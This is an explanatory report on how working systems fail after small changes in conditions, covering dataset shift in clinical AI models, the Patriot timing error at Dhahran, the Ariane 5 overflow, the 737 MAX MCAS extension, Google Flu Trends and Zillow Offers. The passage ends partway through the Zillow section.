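# When Working Technology Fails After a Small Change in Conditions: Cases, Causes and Early Warning

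## What does it mean for a working system to fall outside its conditions?

A technical system can work well for months or years and then become useless or dangerous after a change that looked too small to matter, such as a longer running time, a new supplier, a power cut or one added line of instructions. These failures occur in engineering, forecasting, medicine, driverless cars and the large language models behind chatbots. In many cases the system still does what it always did, with no part broken, but that behaviour is no longer right under the new conditions.

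Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health-care provider, uses a machine-learning model to estimate which chronically ill patients are likely to need a hospital bed within a year, so that nurses can contact those at highest risk first. One of the model's 48 inputs is a blood measurement, lactate dehydrogenase. In March 2023 Clalit switched to a new testing kit for it, and the results began to drift from those in the model's training data. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports that automatic checks on the inputs caught the change in mid-2023. In the paper's simulation of what would have happened without a correction, the risk scores of nearly 10% of patients moved by more than 0.1% after 18 months, and those of about 1% moved by more than 1%. These effects are small, but the same change in an input that carried more weight could have done more harm.

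A system's operating conditions are the range of inputs, surroundings and uses for which its makers designed or tested it. Some are explicit, like the maximum load on the plate inside a lift, but many are not. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* warns that a computer model trained on results from one laboratory platform may do badly on another, even where the measurements are nominally standardised. The make of a test kit can therefore be one of the model's operating conditions, though few people would think to list it.

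Machine learning systems have more unwritten conditions, because the model derives its rule from past examples and nobody spells the rule out. Developers check the model on examples they held back, on data from a later period at the same institution, or on data from elsewhere. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after release, accepts all three as sound ways to estimate performance under conditions like those of the test data, but objects that those conditions rarely stay the same in hospitals, where workflows, record-keeping and software keep changing.

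### Three ways to leave the tested range

Sometimes the conditions around an unchanged system change, and the cause can be man-made. In the *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe the US government's introduction of new diagnostic codes and payment groups for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while reported mortality among these patients fell. A model trained on the older records would have been applied to a very different group of "sepsis patients", largely because hospitals had a new reason to record the diagnosis.

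In other cases somebody changes the system, and a resulting loss of quality is called a regression (unrelated to the statistical method). A supplier may make the change without the user asking for it. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, notes that companies selling language models may alter the model, its training or its safety mechanisms, and that the same question can then produce a different answer. Engineers look for regressions by rerunning a fixed set of test cases after every change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends such sets for detecting the return of known failures. Because the cases never change, a clear fall in the score points to the system as the cause, but a perfect score is no evidence that the system still suits current patients.

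Finally, people may move an unchanged system to a new place or use it for a new purpose. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical models degrade, treats this "cross-environment variation" as separate from change over time. A typical move is from hospital to general practice. A risk model built on hospital admissions can give misleading figures there, because hospital patients are usually sicker and a family doctor has often already filtered them.

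The boundary between a system and its surroundings is partly a matter of convention, and writers on clinical AI draw it in different places. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* counts a new template for patient records as a change to the clinical system. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* classes new reporting formats as changes in the local environment, along with new analysers and new patients. The practical question is who can undo the change. An operator who has released a bad version can return to the previous one (a rollback). Clalit could not have solved its problem that way, because an older version of the model would have received its numbers from the same new kit.

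### What moves in the data

Statisticians sort these failures by what changed in the data, not by who or what changed it. A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. Papers define such shifts differently. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) uses "dataset shift" only when the mismatch makes the system perform worse. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan et al., 2025) uses "data shift" for any change in the data between training and use, and reserves "data drift" for gradual change over time. The broader definition is more useful for monitoring because it doesn't assume that a shift does damage.

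Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes, while the relation between the inputs and the correct answer, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, an estate agent might have a price formula based mostly on sales of small flats when large houses start coming onto the market. Buyers value floor space and gardens just as they did before. But the formula was based on few sales of large houses, so it may misprice them, and the agent now has many to price.

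Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs, P(Y), while what each outcome looks like, P(X|Y), stays the same. The standard example is influenza in winter. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) uses this example under the name "prior probability shift". A person with flu has much the same fever and cough in January as in August, but more people have flu in January, so any one fever is more likely to be flu. Because the same symptom now implies a different probability of flu, label shift is easy to mistake for the next kind.

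Under concept shift, the relation between input and correct answer itself changes. *What is Model Drift?*, a glossary entry from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), gives the example of a fraud detector. Shopping habits changed fundamentally in the pandemic, so a detector trained on earlier purchases might do badly afterwards. A run of large online orders from someone who had always shopped in person might once have suggested a stolen card, but in April 2020 it suggested that the customer was staying home because of a lockdown. Many papers call this "concept drift", among them *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), which lists new medical guidelines and changes in clinical practice among its causes.

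Real cases rarely fit a single category. A new test kit, for example, visibly shifts the input numbers, as in covariate shift, but it can also change how those numbers relate to risk. If the new kit reads 20% higher than the old one, a patient who would have scored 200 now scores 240, so a result of 240 indicates a different degree of illness than it did before. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of this problem. A sepsis model fails at a second hospital, and the investigators try the usual statistical remedy for covariate shift, which gives more weight to training cases that resemble the new patients. This barely helps, because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment and the measurements need to be calibrated.

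Butler and colleagues judge that most shifts in health care are mixed. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses, gives a reason for this. When patients use health services differently, their access to laboratory tests may also change, so several inputs shift together. A fall in accuracy doesn't show which kind of shift caused it. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* discusses a warning system for dangerous drops in blood pressure that could become less accurate because the patients are different or because the same signs have come to mean something else.

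Sometimes the change happens almost entirely inside the computer. The team that monitors Control Tower, a Mayo Clinic model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care, noticed a gradual decline in troponin tests, which doctors use to detect heart damage. The clinic had adopted a new laboratory code for troponin that was not in the training data. Faust and colleagues report that linking the new code to the old input solved the problem.

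### When an unchanged alarm becomes a worse one

Whether a shift matters depends on what one measures. For a disease alarm, sensitivity is the share of people with the disease for whom it sounds, and specificity is the share of people without the disease for whom it stays silent. A nurse who hears the alarm wants to know how likely the patient is to have the disease. A third measure gives that likelihood, the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are correct.

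Suppose the alarm has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and is used on two groups of 1,000 patients, one in which 10% have the disease and one in which 2% do.

| Per 1,000 patients | Disease in 10% | Disease in 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Missed patients | 20 | 4 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 14% |
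| Overall accuracy | 89.0% | 89.8% |

Nothing in the alarm has changed. It still finds four sick patients in five and still sounds for one healthy patient in ten. There are just fewer sick people to find and slightly more healthy people to sound for. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × frequency) ÷ [sensitivity × frequency + (1 − specificity) × (1 − frequency)],

where frequency is the share of patients who have the disease. The arithmetic is easier in odds. This alarm multiplies the odds of disease by 80% ÷ 10%, or 8, wherever it is in use. Odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9, which is 47%; odds of 1 to 49 become 8 to 49, which is 14%. To be right 47% of the time in the second group at the same sensitivity, the alarm would need a specificity of about 98%.

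Overall accuracy, in the last row of the table, rose slightly even though the alarm became far less useful, so a manager who watched only accuracy would have seen an improvement. This happened because most of the correct answers are cases in which the alarm stayed silent for a healthy person.

This is pure label shift. A real move from a hospital to general practice would probably be worse, because patients in general practice tend to be at an earlier stage of disease and the alarm might miss more of them.

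Most medical models produce a score, and their users choose the threshold at which an alarm sounds. Researchers often judge the scores by AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold or on how common the disease is, so it is useful for comparing models, but it would be the same in both columns of the table.

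AUC and positive predictive value can also move in opposite directions in real hospitals, so neither can substitute for the other. CHARTwatch is a system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto that warns staff when a patient on the general medical ward is likely to deteriorate. Its developers set the threshold to reach a positive predictive value of 0.40, after clinicians said they would accept about two false alerts for each true one. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) compared a test period in early 2020 with the first 19 months of use. For a broad outcome (death, or transfer to intensive care, a step-up unit or palliative care), AUC rose from 0.735 to 0.768 and positive predictive value fell from 0.306 to 0.272. For death or transfer to intensive care alone, AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.759 and positive predictive value rose from 0.172 to 0.257. The test period included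 the first months of the pandemic, which may explain some of these changes.

The positive predictive value of the Veterans Health Administration's model fell over time, and its false positives increased. *From model failure to system harm* cites this case to warn that hospitals may miss a growing workload for staff if they monitor only how well a model ranks patients.

### Which failures count

The cases in the following sections meet four criteria. The system was in real use, or its operators had launched it, so a laboratory demonstration alone does not qualify. The change looked minor beforehand. The resulting loss was large or dangerous. An investigation or measurement documents what happened.

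"Looked minor beforehand" is the hardest of these to apply, because after an accident every cause looks obvious. A reasonable sign that a change looked minor is that the people in charge saw no need for a new test before they went ahead.

The Clalit test kit case would not meet the condition about size, because monitoring caught the shift and the simulated effect was small. Many similar changes do no damage. When two Toronto hospitals upgraded to a more sensitive troponin test in 2015, Subasri and colleagues found no detectable shift in the data. St. Michael's made the same kind of switch while CHARTwatch was still running without sending alerts to staff, and Pou-Prom and colleagues rescaled the input to handle it. Because a collection of failures omits such cases, it can show how a small change does harm but not how often small changes do.

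This report covers failures that nobody intended and that came about through maintenance, growth, weather or ordinary use. It excludes deliberate attacks, even those that alter very little, because an attacker searches for an input that will break the system.

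## How did small changes of use defeat a missile defence, a rocket and an airliner?

Some of the clearest cases come from conventional engineering, because investigators can read a program line by line and find the assumption that stopped being true. The software in the Patriot missile battery, the Ariane 5 rocket and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner did not use machine learning. It ran as programmed, but in conditions its designers had not planned for.

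### Patriot at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, towards the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers and wounding 97 people. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, no Patriot missiles were launched to intercept it. The battery protecting the local air base had been running continuously for more than 100 hours.

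In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time. The Army had designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles over Europe, flying at up to about Mach 2 (1,500 miles per hour). A battery would move every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries guarded fixed sites such as airfields and ports, so crews had less reason to move them or switch them off. The Scuds also flew faster, at about Mach 5 (3,750 miles per hour).

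A Patriot radar begins by searching its whole beam. When it detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where the object will be next. It then processes only the signals from a limited area around that point, called the "range gate". If the object appears inside the gate, the computer treats it as a Scud and the battery can fire. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer filters out the real missile.

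The clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched the system on. To predict a position, the software had to convert that count into seconds, which amounts to multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction, just as one third is in decimal, and the computer's registers (the small stores it uses for arithmetic) held only 24 bits. GAO's figures match a value cut off after 23 binary places, 838,860 ÷ 8,388,608, which is too small by about 0.00000009537. The clock error is this shortfall multiplied by the number of ticks:

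- after 8 hours, 288,000 ticks × 0.00000009537 = 0.0275 seconds
- after 100 hours, 3,600,000 ticks × 0.00000009537 = 0.3433 seconds

GAO worked out how far each error would move the range gate away from a Scud:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
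| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, somewhat faster than GAO's figure for a Scud, so the shift at Dhahran may have been closer to 575 metres. Either shift was far too large for the system to track the missile. Officials at the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, told GAO that tracking a Scud becomes impossible once the gate has shifted by 50%, which happens after about 20 hours. At the same rate, the gate would shift by 250% in 100 hours.

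The error hardly mattered in the use the Army had planned. After the system has run for four hours, the same calculation gives a shift of about 9 metres for an aircraft flying at Mach 2.

The Army had two weeks' warning. On 11 February the Project Office received Israeli data that showed a 20% shift after 8 hours. The data came from recorders that Israeli commanders had attached to their Patriots. American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared the devices would shut the system down. Officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual, because they assumed that other crews did not run a battery for 8 hours or more at a time. They confirmed the problem and released a correction on 16 February, but they never used the Israeli figure to work out how long a battery could run before it became useless. At 20% in 8 hours, or 2.5% an hour, the shift would reach 50% in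 20 hours.

On 21 February the office sent users a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, without saying how long that was. Officials presumed no crew would run a battery long enough for tracking to fail. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because wartime transport took time to arrange. Crews could have avoided the problem without new software by turning the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. The Army could have sent that instruction by message as soon as it confirmed the Israeli data.

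A long test run with a fast target would have exposed the fault. By September 1991 the Army had carried out an endurance test.

### Ariane 5 flight 501, 1996

At Dhahran, the same missile defence system was used in a different way. The Ariane 5 programme moved a working component from one rocket to another that accelerated faster.

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket swerved off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The European and French space agencies appointed an inquiry board led by Jacques-Louis Lions. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design, particularly its software, was almost the same as on Ariane 4.

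Before launch, this unit has to work out which way is down and which way is north. This procedure, called alignment, gives meaningful results only while the rocket stands still, and on earlier Arianes it took 45 minutes or more. If the countdown stopped in the last few seconds, repeating the full alignment could use up a short launch window. Engineers therefore let the alignment function continue for 50 seconds after the unit switched to flight mode, which gave the ground equipment time to take back control. This proved useful once, in 1989. In a normal countdown, the function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, when it served no purpose.

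Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and didn't need the feature. The team kept it "for commonality reasons". The board presumed they had thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

The function calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4's path, the value could not reach that limit in the first 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value exceeded the limit and the conversion failed. The function was due to stop about ten seconds later.

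The error occurred in a useless calculation, but it destroyed the rocket because the specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any software error of this kind. The processor could not restart because the rocket's orientation is too difficult to recalculate in flight.

Ariane 5 carried a backup inertial unit, but it had the same hardware and software and was on the same rocket, so it encountered the same excessive number. The backup shut down first, less than a tenth of a second before the active unit. A spare protects against random faults, such as a broken component, because two units are unlikely to break at the same moment, but it doesn't protect against an error that both units share. Lions attributes the shutdown rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware failures, and notes that the rule switched off two healthy units.

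The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which read it as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the oncoming air, the air pressure tore its boosters loose, and the self-destruct system triggered.

Engineers had looked for overflows of this kind years earlier. They found seven variables that could cause one but protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80% and partly because they reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anybody had used trajectory data to check these assumptions. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements.

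That omission also explains the missed tests. The supplier tested the unit rigorously against its specification, which did not include Ariane 5's trajectory. The programme's full flight simulations used the new trajectory, and the team originally planned to connect the real inertial units to them. In 1992 the team decided to use software substitutes instead, because it considered the real units already qualified and because the test equipment could not reproduce their precision. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but objected to the assumption that use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit for a different rocket. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with flight 501's actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

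### The extension of MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing expanded the role of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) while the 737 MAX was still in development. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher on the wing. In some manoeuvres, they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added MCAS to counter this. The software tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It acts when the pilot is flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is too high.

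MCAS was first designed to work only at high speed, in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet. According to the *Final Committee Report* of the US House Transportation Committee's investigation, it needed both a high angle of attack and a high g-force (the load that people on board feel in a tight turn), and it could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the MAX was certified, test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March, Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* notes that this extended MCAS from extreme manoeuvres to normal flight conditions.

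The MAX has two sensors for the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. In the first design, a faulty sensor alone should not have started MCAS in ordinary flight, because the g-force also had to be high. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the delivered version without this second condition. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading was still high, MCAS would start again five seconds later. The limit of 2.5 degrees therefore applied to each activation, not to the total.

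On 29 October 2018 the left sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, and MCAS started again. Later this happened more than 20 times in six minutes. Eventually the pilots no longer fully countered the movement, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after one of its sensors read 59 degrees higher than the other, killing 157 people.

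A warning came before the first crash too. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, another crew had the same sensor fault and nose-down movements. They cut the power to the stabilizer motor, trimmed by hand and landed safely. According to the NTSB, the captain told an engineer about a warning light and disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings. The NTSB does not mention any report of the stabilizer's movements.

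#### Why the hazard assessment no longer held

Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, a category less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", for failures that make an aircraft harder to control or add to the crew's workload. In choosing this rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the moving trim wheel or the heavier controls, recognise the familiar fault of a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for it. House Transportation Committee investigators found that Boeing expected this to take about four seconds.

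After Boeing enlarged MCAS, it reassessed the hazard by having pilots evaluate the new version in a motion simulator, and the rating stayed the same. But the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced only the stabilizer's movement, not the faults that could cause it. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produces airspeed and altitude alerts. The crews had to work out which problem to deal with first while the nose kept going down. On the two accident flights and the earlier Lion Air flight, the pilots responded in three different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumptions.

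So the tests covered how far the stabilizer moved, but not the circumstances in which it would move. This mattered less while MCAS was weak and rarely active. Once a single faulty sensor could trigger a much stronger version soon after take-off, the main protection against a crash was a quick and correct response from the pilots.

The rating also determined how closely Boeing had to examine the design. Indonesian investigators, quoted by the aviation website AirInsight, concluded that a "major" rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. According to the House committee, Boeing did not assess MCAS as dangerous enough to need a second sensor. Boeing's earlier MCAS, on the KC-46 military tanker, used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the stick.

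Boeing engineers asked about some of these weaknesses. In December 2015, one asked whether a single sensor failure could cause trouble. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his trim inputs, an engineer asked what would happen if the angle reading was faulty. A colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. Reviewers met a week later, decided on a small adjustment and saw no need for a redesign. They concluded in the minutes: "All changes are minimal / low collateral damage, therefore no additional flight testing."

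Investigators and Boeing disagree about how much the company told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing told the House committee that it had informed the FAA of the wider speed range many times, and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports that an official inspector found Boeing had submitted no documents detailing the change, and that FAA flight-test staff knew about it but key certification engineers did not. Both accounts can be true, because people who watched a test flight would have seen the new behaviour, while the engineers who judged safety on paper still had a description of the old one.

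MCAS was not the only cause of the Lion Air crash. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). But the problems the FAA (2022) listed in its own review closely match the design history: the single sensor, the repeated commands and the authority to move the stabilizer so far. Boeing addressed all three in its redesign. MCAS now starts only if both sensors agree, activates once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabilizer so far that pilots can't override it with the control column.

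### Were these simply design errors?

One objection is that changed conditions explain little here, because the engineers simply made mistakes. Lions blames "specification and design errors". A more precise clock conversion would have protected the Patriot battery at any running time, and a flight control that depends on one sensor looks wrong at any airspeed.

The faults survived for so long because a flawed system has the same record as a sound one until conditions expose the flaw. The Patriot's rounding error was present from the first minute of every run, but in a deployment of the planned length it would have moved the range gate by only a few metres. Ariane 4 flew repeatedly with the unprotected conversion, on a flight path that could not make it overflow.

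For the same reason, even a thousand successful Ariane 4 flights would have been no better as evidence about this fault, although they would probably have made the team even more reluctant to change the software. After 100 flights without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%, but only for flights like those 100. That estimate does not apply to a rocket that builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

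The 737 MAX fits this argument less well. The first version of MCAS never carried passengers, so it had no record of success in airline service, and there was evidence against it from the start. In a simulator in November 2012, more than three years before the extension, a Boeing test pilot took over ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Transportation Committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA. Boeing mainly carried over its assumption about pilots from earlier aircraft, and it used that assumption for flight controls on all its models. The assumption may have been reasonable for a stabilizer fault on its own, but the extension made it far more important, and nobody tested it with a failed sensor and all the alarms that a failed sensor sets off.

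Engineers can often find such limits without waiting for a failure. The specification of Ariane's inertial unit did not state how its software restricted its use, and Lions argues that such a statement should be compulsory for every critical device. If the specification had given a maximum horizontal velocity, the team could have compared it with the planned trajectory before launch.

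## Why did accurate forecasts stop being accurate?

A forecasting model's assumptions come from past data, so investigators can't look them up in the code the way they did for the Patriot and Ariane. Google Flu Trends estimated flu from web searches, and Zillow Offers bought houses at prices based on an algorithm. Both depended on patterns in people's behavior and went wrong after those patterns changed.

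### How Google turned searches into flu estimates

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, collects weekly reports from doctors on the share of visits that are for flu-like illness and publishes the figures one to two weeks later. Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate the same share with a delay of about one day.

In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) took the 50 million most common US search queries and divided each query's weekly count by all searches in the same place that week. They then tested each query separately against the CDC figures for nine regions, which required 450 million small models. They ranked the queries by correlation, a measure that is 1 when two series rise and fall exactly in step and 0 when they are unrelated. Finally, they added up the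 top-ranked queries in sets of different sizes and found that a set of 45 best matched data they had held back.

The final model had one input, the combined share of searches that used those 45 queries (Q), and one output, the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness (P):

log[P ÷ (1 − P)] = a + b × log[Q ÷ (1 − Q)],

where a and b are constants fitted to the CDC data from 2003 to 2007.

The program ranked search queries without any information about what flu was. The 45 queries it used all concerned flu or related illnesses and remedies, but 19 of the next 55 had nothing to do with flu. Some were about high school basketball, which Americans play during flu season.

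The model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC figures it was fitted to, and 0.97 with CDC figures from 42 later weeks that were not used in the fitting. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that in a pandemic, worried but healthy people might search more and inflate the estimates.

### The pandemic that came in spring

Flu Trends made the opposite error in the first pandemic after its launch. Swine flu (H1N1) reached the United States in spring 2009, and the model almost entirely missed the first wave. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) reported that the correlation between Flu Trends estimates and CDC figures fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 between March and August 2009. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found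 that, during the first wave, the model registered only about 3% of the flu-like visits above the normal level for the season.

In the autumn wave the correlation recovered to 0.92, but the estimates were still much too low, with a typical error of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 before the pandemic. Correlation measures whether two curves move together, regardless of their level, so an operator who watched only correlation would have thought the problem was over.

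A likely cause of the spring failure is overfitting, which means matching accidental features of the training data. Google chose from 50 million queries using 1,152 data points from only four flu seasons. Among so many queries, some will match the flu curve just because they also peak in winter. Searches about basketball were an obvious example, but searches about bronchitis can have the same flaw even though they look relevant. Cook and colleagues found that complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and their symptoms, made up 48% of the original model's search volume, while flu symptoms made up 8%. During the pandemic, people searched for complications less often than the training data would suggest for that amount of flu.

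Cook and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, saw no sign of overfitting when they developed the model, because it did as well on a season they had held back as on the others. But that was also an ordinary winter season, so a query that tracked winter rather than flu would have passed the same test.

### Two years of overestimates

In September 2009 Google introduced a new version of Flu Trends that used about 160 queries and was fitted partly to data from the pandemic's first months. Its later errors were in the opposite direction, with estimates too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season, and at one point in 2012–13 they were more than double the CDC figure. Olson and colleagues put the 2012–13 peak at 6.1% of doctor visits in the official data and 10.6% in Flu Trends. *Improving Google Flu Trends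 Estimates for the United States through Transformation* notes that the estimated peak also came three weeks late.

Changes to Google's search service may explain this better than seasonal queries do, because flu was now arriving in winter again. Engineers were constantly changing the service, and *Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024) cites 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest related searches, so someone who looked up flu might be offered a search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it reported that searches for symptoms such as "fever" now returned possible diagnoses, which could prompt people to look up how a cold differs from flu. The model would have counted these extra searches as extra illness. This is concept shift, because the same volume of searches now corresponded to less flu.

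The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. Searches for flu treatments and for the difference between colds and flu did rise and fall with the model's errors, but Google never published the model's list of queries, so outsiders couldn't check whether it included these. Google's Flu Trends team instead blamed heavy media coverage of a severe flu season, in a statement quoted in *Continuous Artificial Prediction Markets as a Syndromic Surveillance Technique* (2020). That may explain part of the error in 2012–13, but the overestimates had started more than a year earlier, in August 2011. Critics also pointed out that the 2009 version had worked during earlier scares over bird flu and swine flu, though this is weaker evidence than it looks because Google had built that version using data from both periods.

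### Why old official figures did better

Flu levels usually change gradually, so the level two weeks ago is a good guide to the level now. A simple forecast from two-week-old CDC data, adjusted for the time of year, had an average error 36% lower than that of Flu Trends. Even three-week-old CDC data gave better forecasts than Flu Trends. The search data were still useful, though. A model that combined them with the old CDC data had an error 52% lower than that of Flu Trends alone.

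A forecast based on official figures is also corrected each time a new figure comes out. Flu Trends had no such correction, although its errors were easy to predict because an overestimate one week usually meant another the next. Suppose the model estimated 3% for a past week and the CDC then reported 2%. Dividing the current estimate by 1.5 would remove most of the error if the model was still overestimating by a similar proportion. Google had planned to refit the model every year, but the 2009 version was still running in 2013.

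*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) introduced a model with regular correction built in. ARGO combines past official flu figures with data on how often people make particular searches, and re-estimates the weight of each as new data arrive, so a search's weight changes if people start using it differently. ARGO outperformed every earlier model based on Google searches, including the last version of Flu Trends, even though it used only the lower-quality search data that Google makes public. Google stopped publishing Flu Trends estimates in August 2015. Researchers have continued to develop ARGO and similar models, and *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) still treats search data as useful for flu forecasts.

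### How Zillow's pricing errors became losses

A company that makes binding offers based on forecasts loses money when they are wrong, whereas a public health official can ignore a bad flu estimate. Zillow, a US property website, began buying houses in 2018 through a programme called Zillow Offers. It made owners cash offers, renovated the houses it bought and resold them, so it had to predict what each house would sell for three to six months later.

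A company in this business can lose money even if its forecasts are right on average, because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose Zillow makes offers on 300 houses, each of which will resell for $400,000. A hundred offers are $20,000 too low, a hundred are exactly right and a hundred are $20,000 too high. Owners have some idea of what their houses are worth, so they accept 10% of the low offers, 50% of the correct ones and 90% of the high ones. Zillow buys 10 + 50 + 90 = 150 houses. It saves $20,000 on each of 10 houses and overpays by $20,000 on each of 90, a net loss of $1.6 million before fees and repairs.

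The loss can grow either because the forecasts become less accurate, doubling the errors to $40,000 in each direction, or because managers add $20,000 to every offer. For both cases, assume that every owner accepts an offer that is $40,000 too high and none accepts one that is $40,000 too low.

| | Original offers | Errors twice as large | $20,000 added to every offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses bought | 150 | 150 | 240 |
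| Average overpayment per house | $10,667 | $26,667 | $24,167 |
| Total overpayment | $1.6 million | $4.0 million | $5.8 million |

The loss per house is similar in the last two columns. The main difference is that higher offers also bring in many more houses.

Zillow's purchases rose quickly. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 2 November Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its house-buying programme, Zillow Offers, and cut about 25% of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million and expected a further $240 million to $265 million in losses in the fourth quarter. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter.

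RISMedia (2021) reported that Zillow held about 9,800 houses at that point and had agreed to buy another 8,200. The write-down and expected losses averaged roughly $30,000 a house across all 18,000. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was offering about 7,000 houses to investors for $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each, so the average loss was about 7% or 8% of the price.

### An unpredictable market or deliberate overbidding?

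Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the market, saying that the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". Some outsiders agreed, including Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing data company Zonda, who said in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* that "COVID broke our models". Zillow also gave a financial reason. According to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, the company had concluded that the programme would need too much capital to become consistently profitable.

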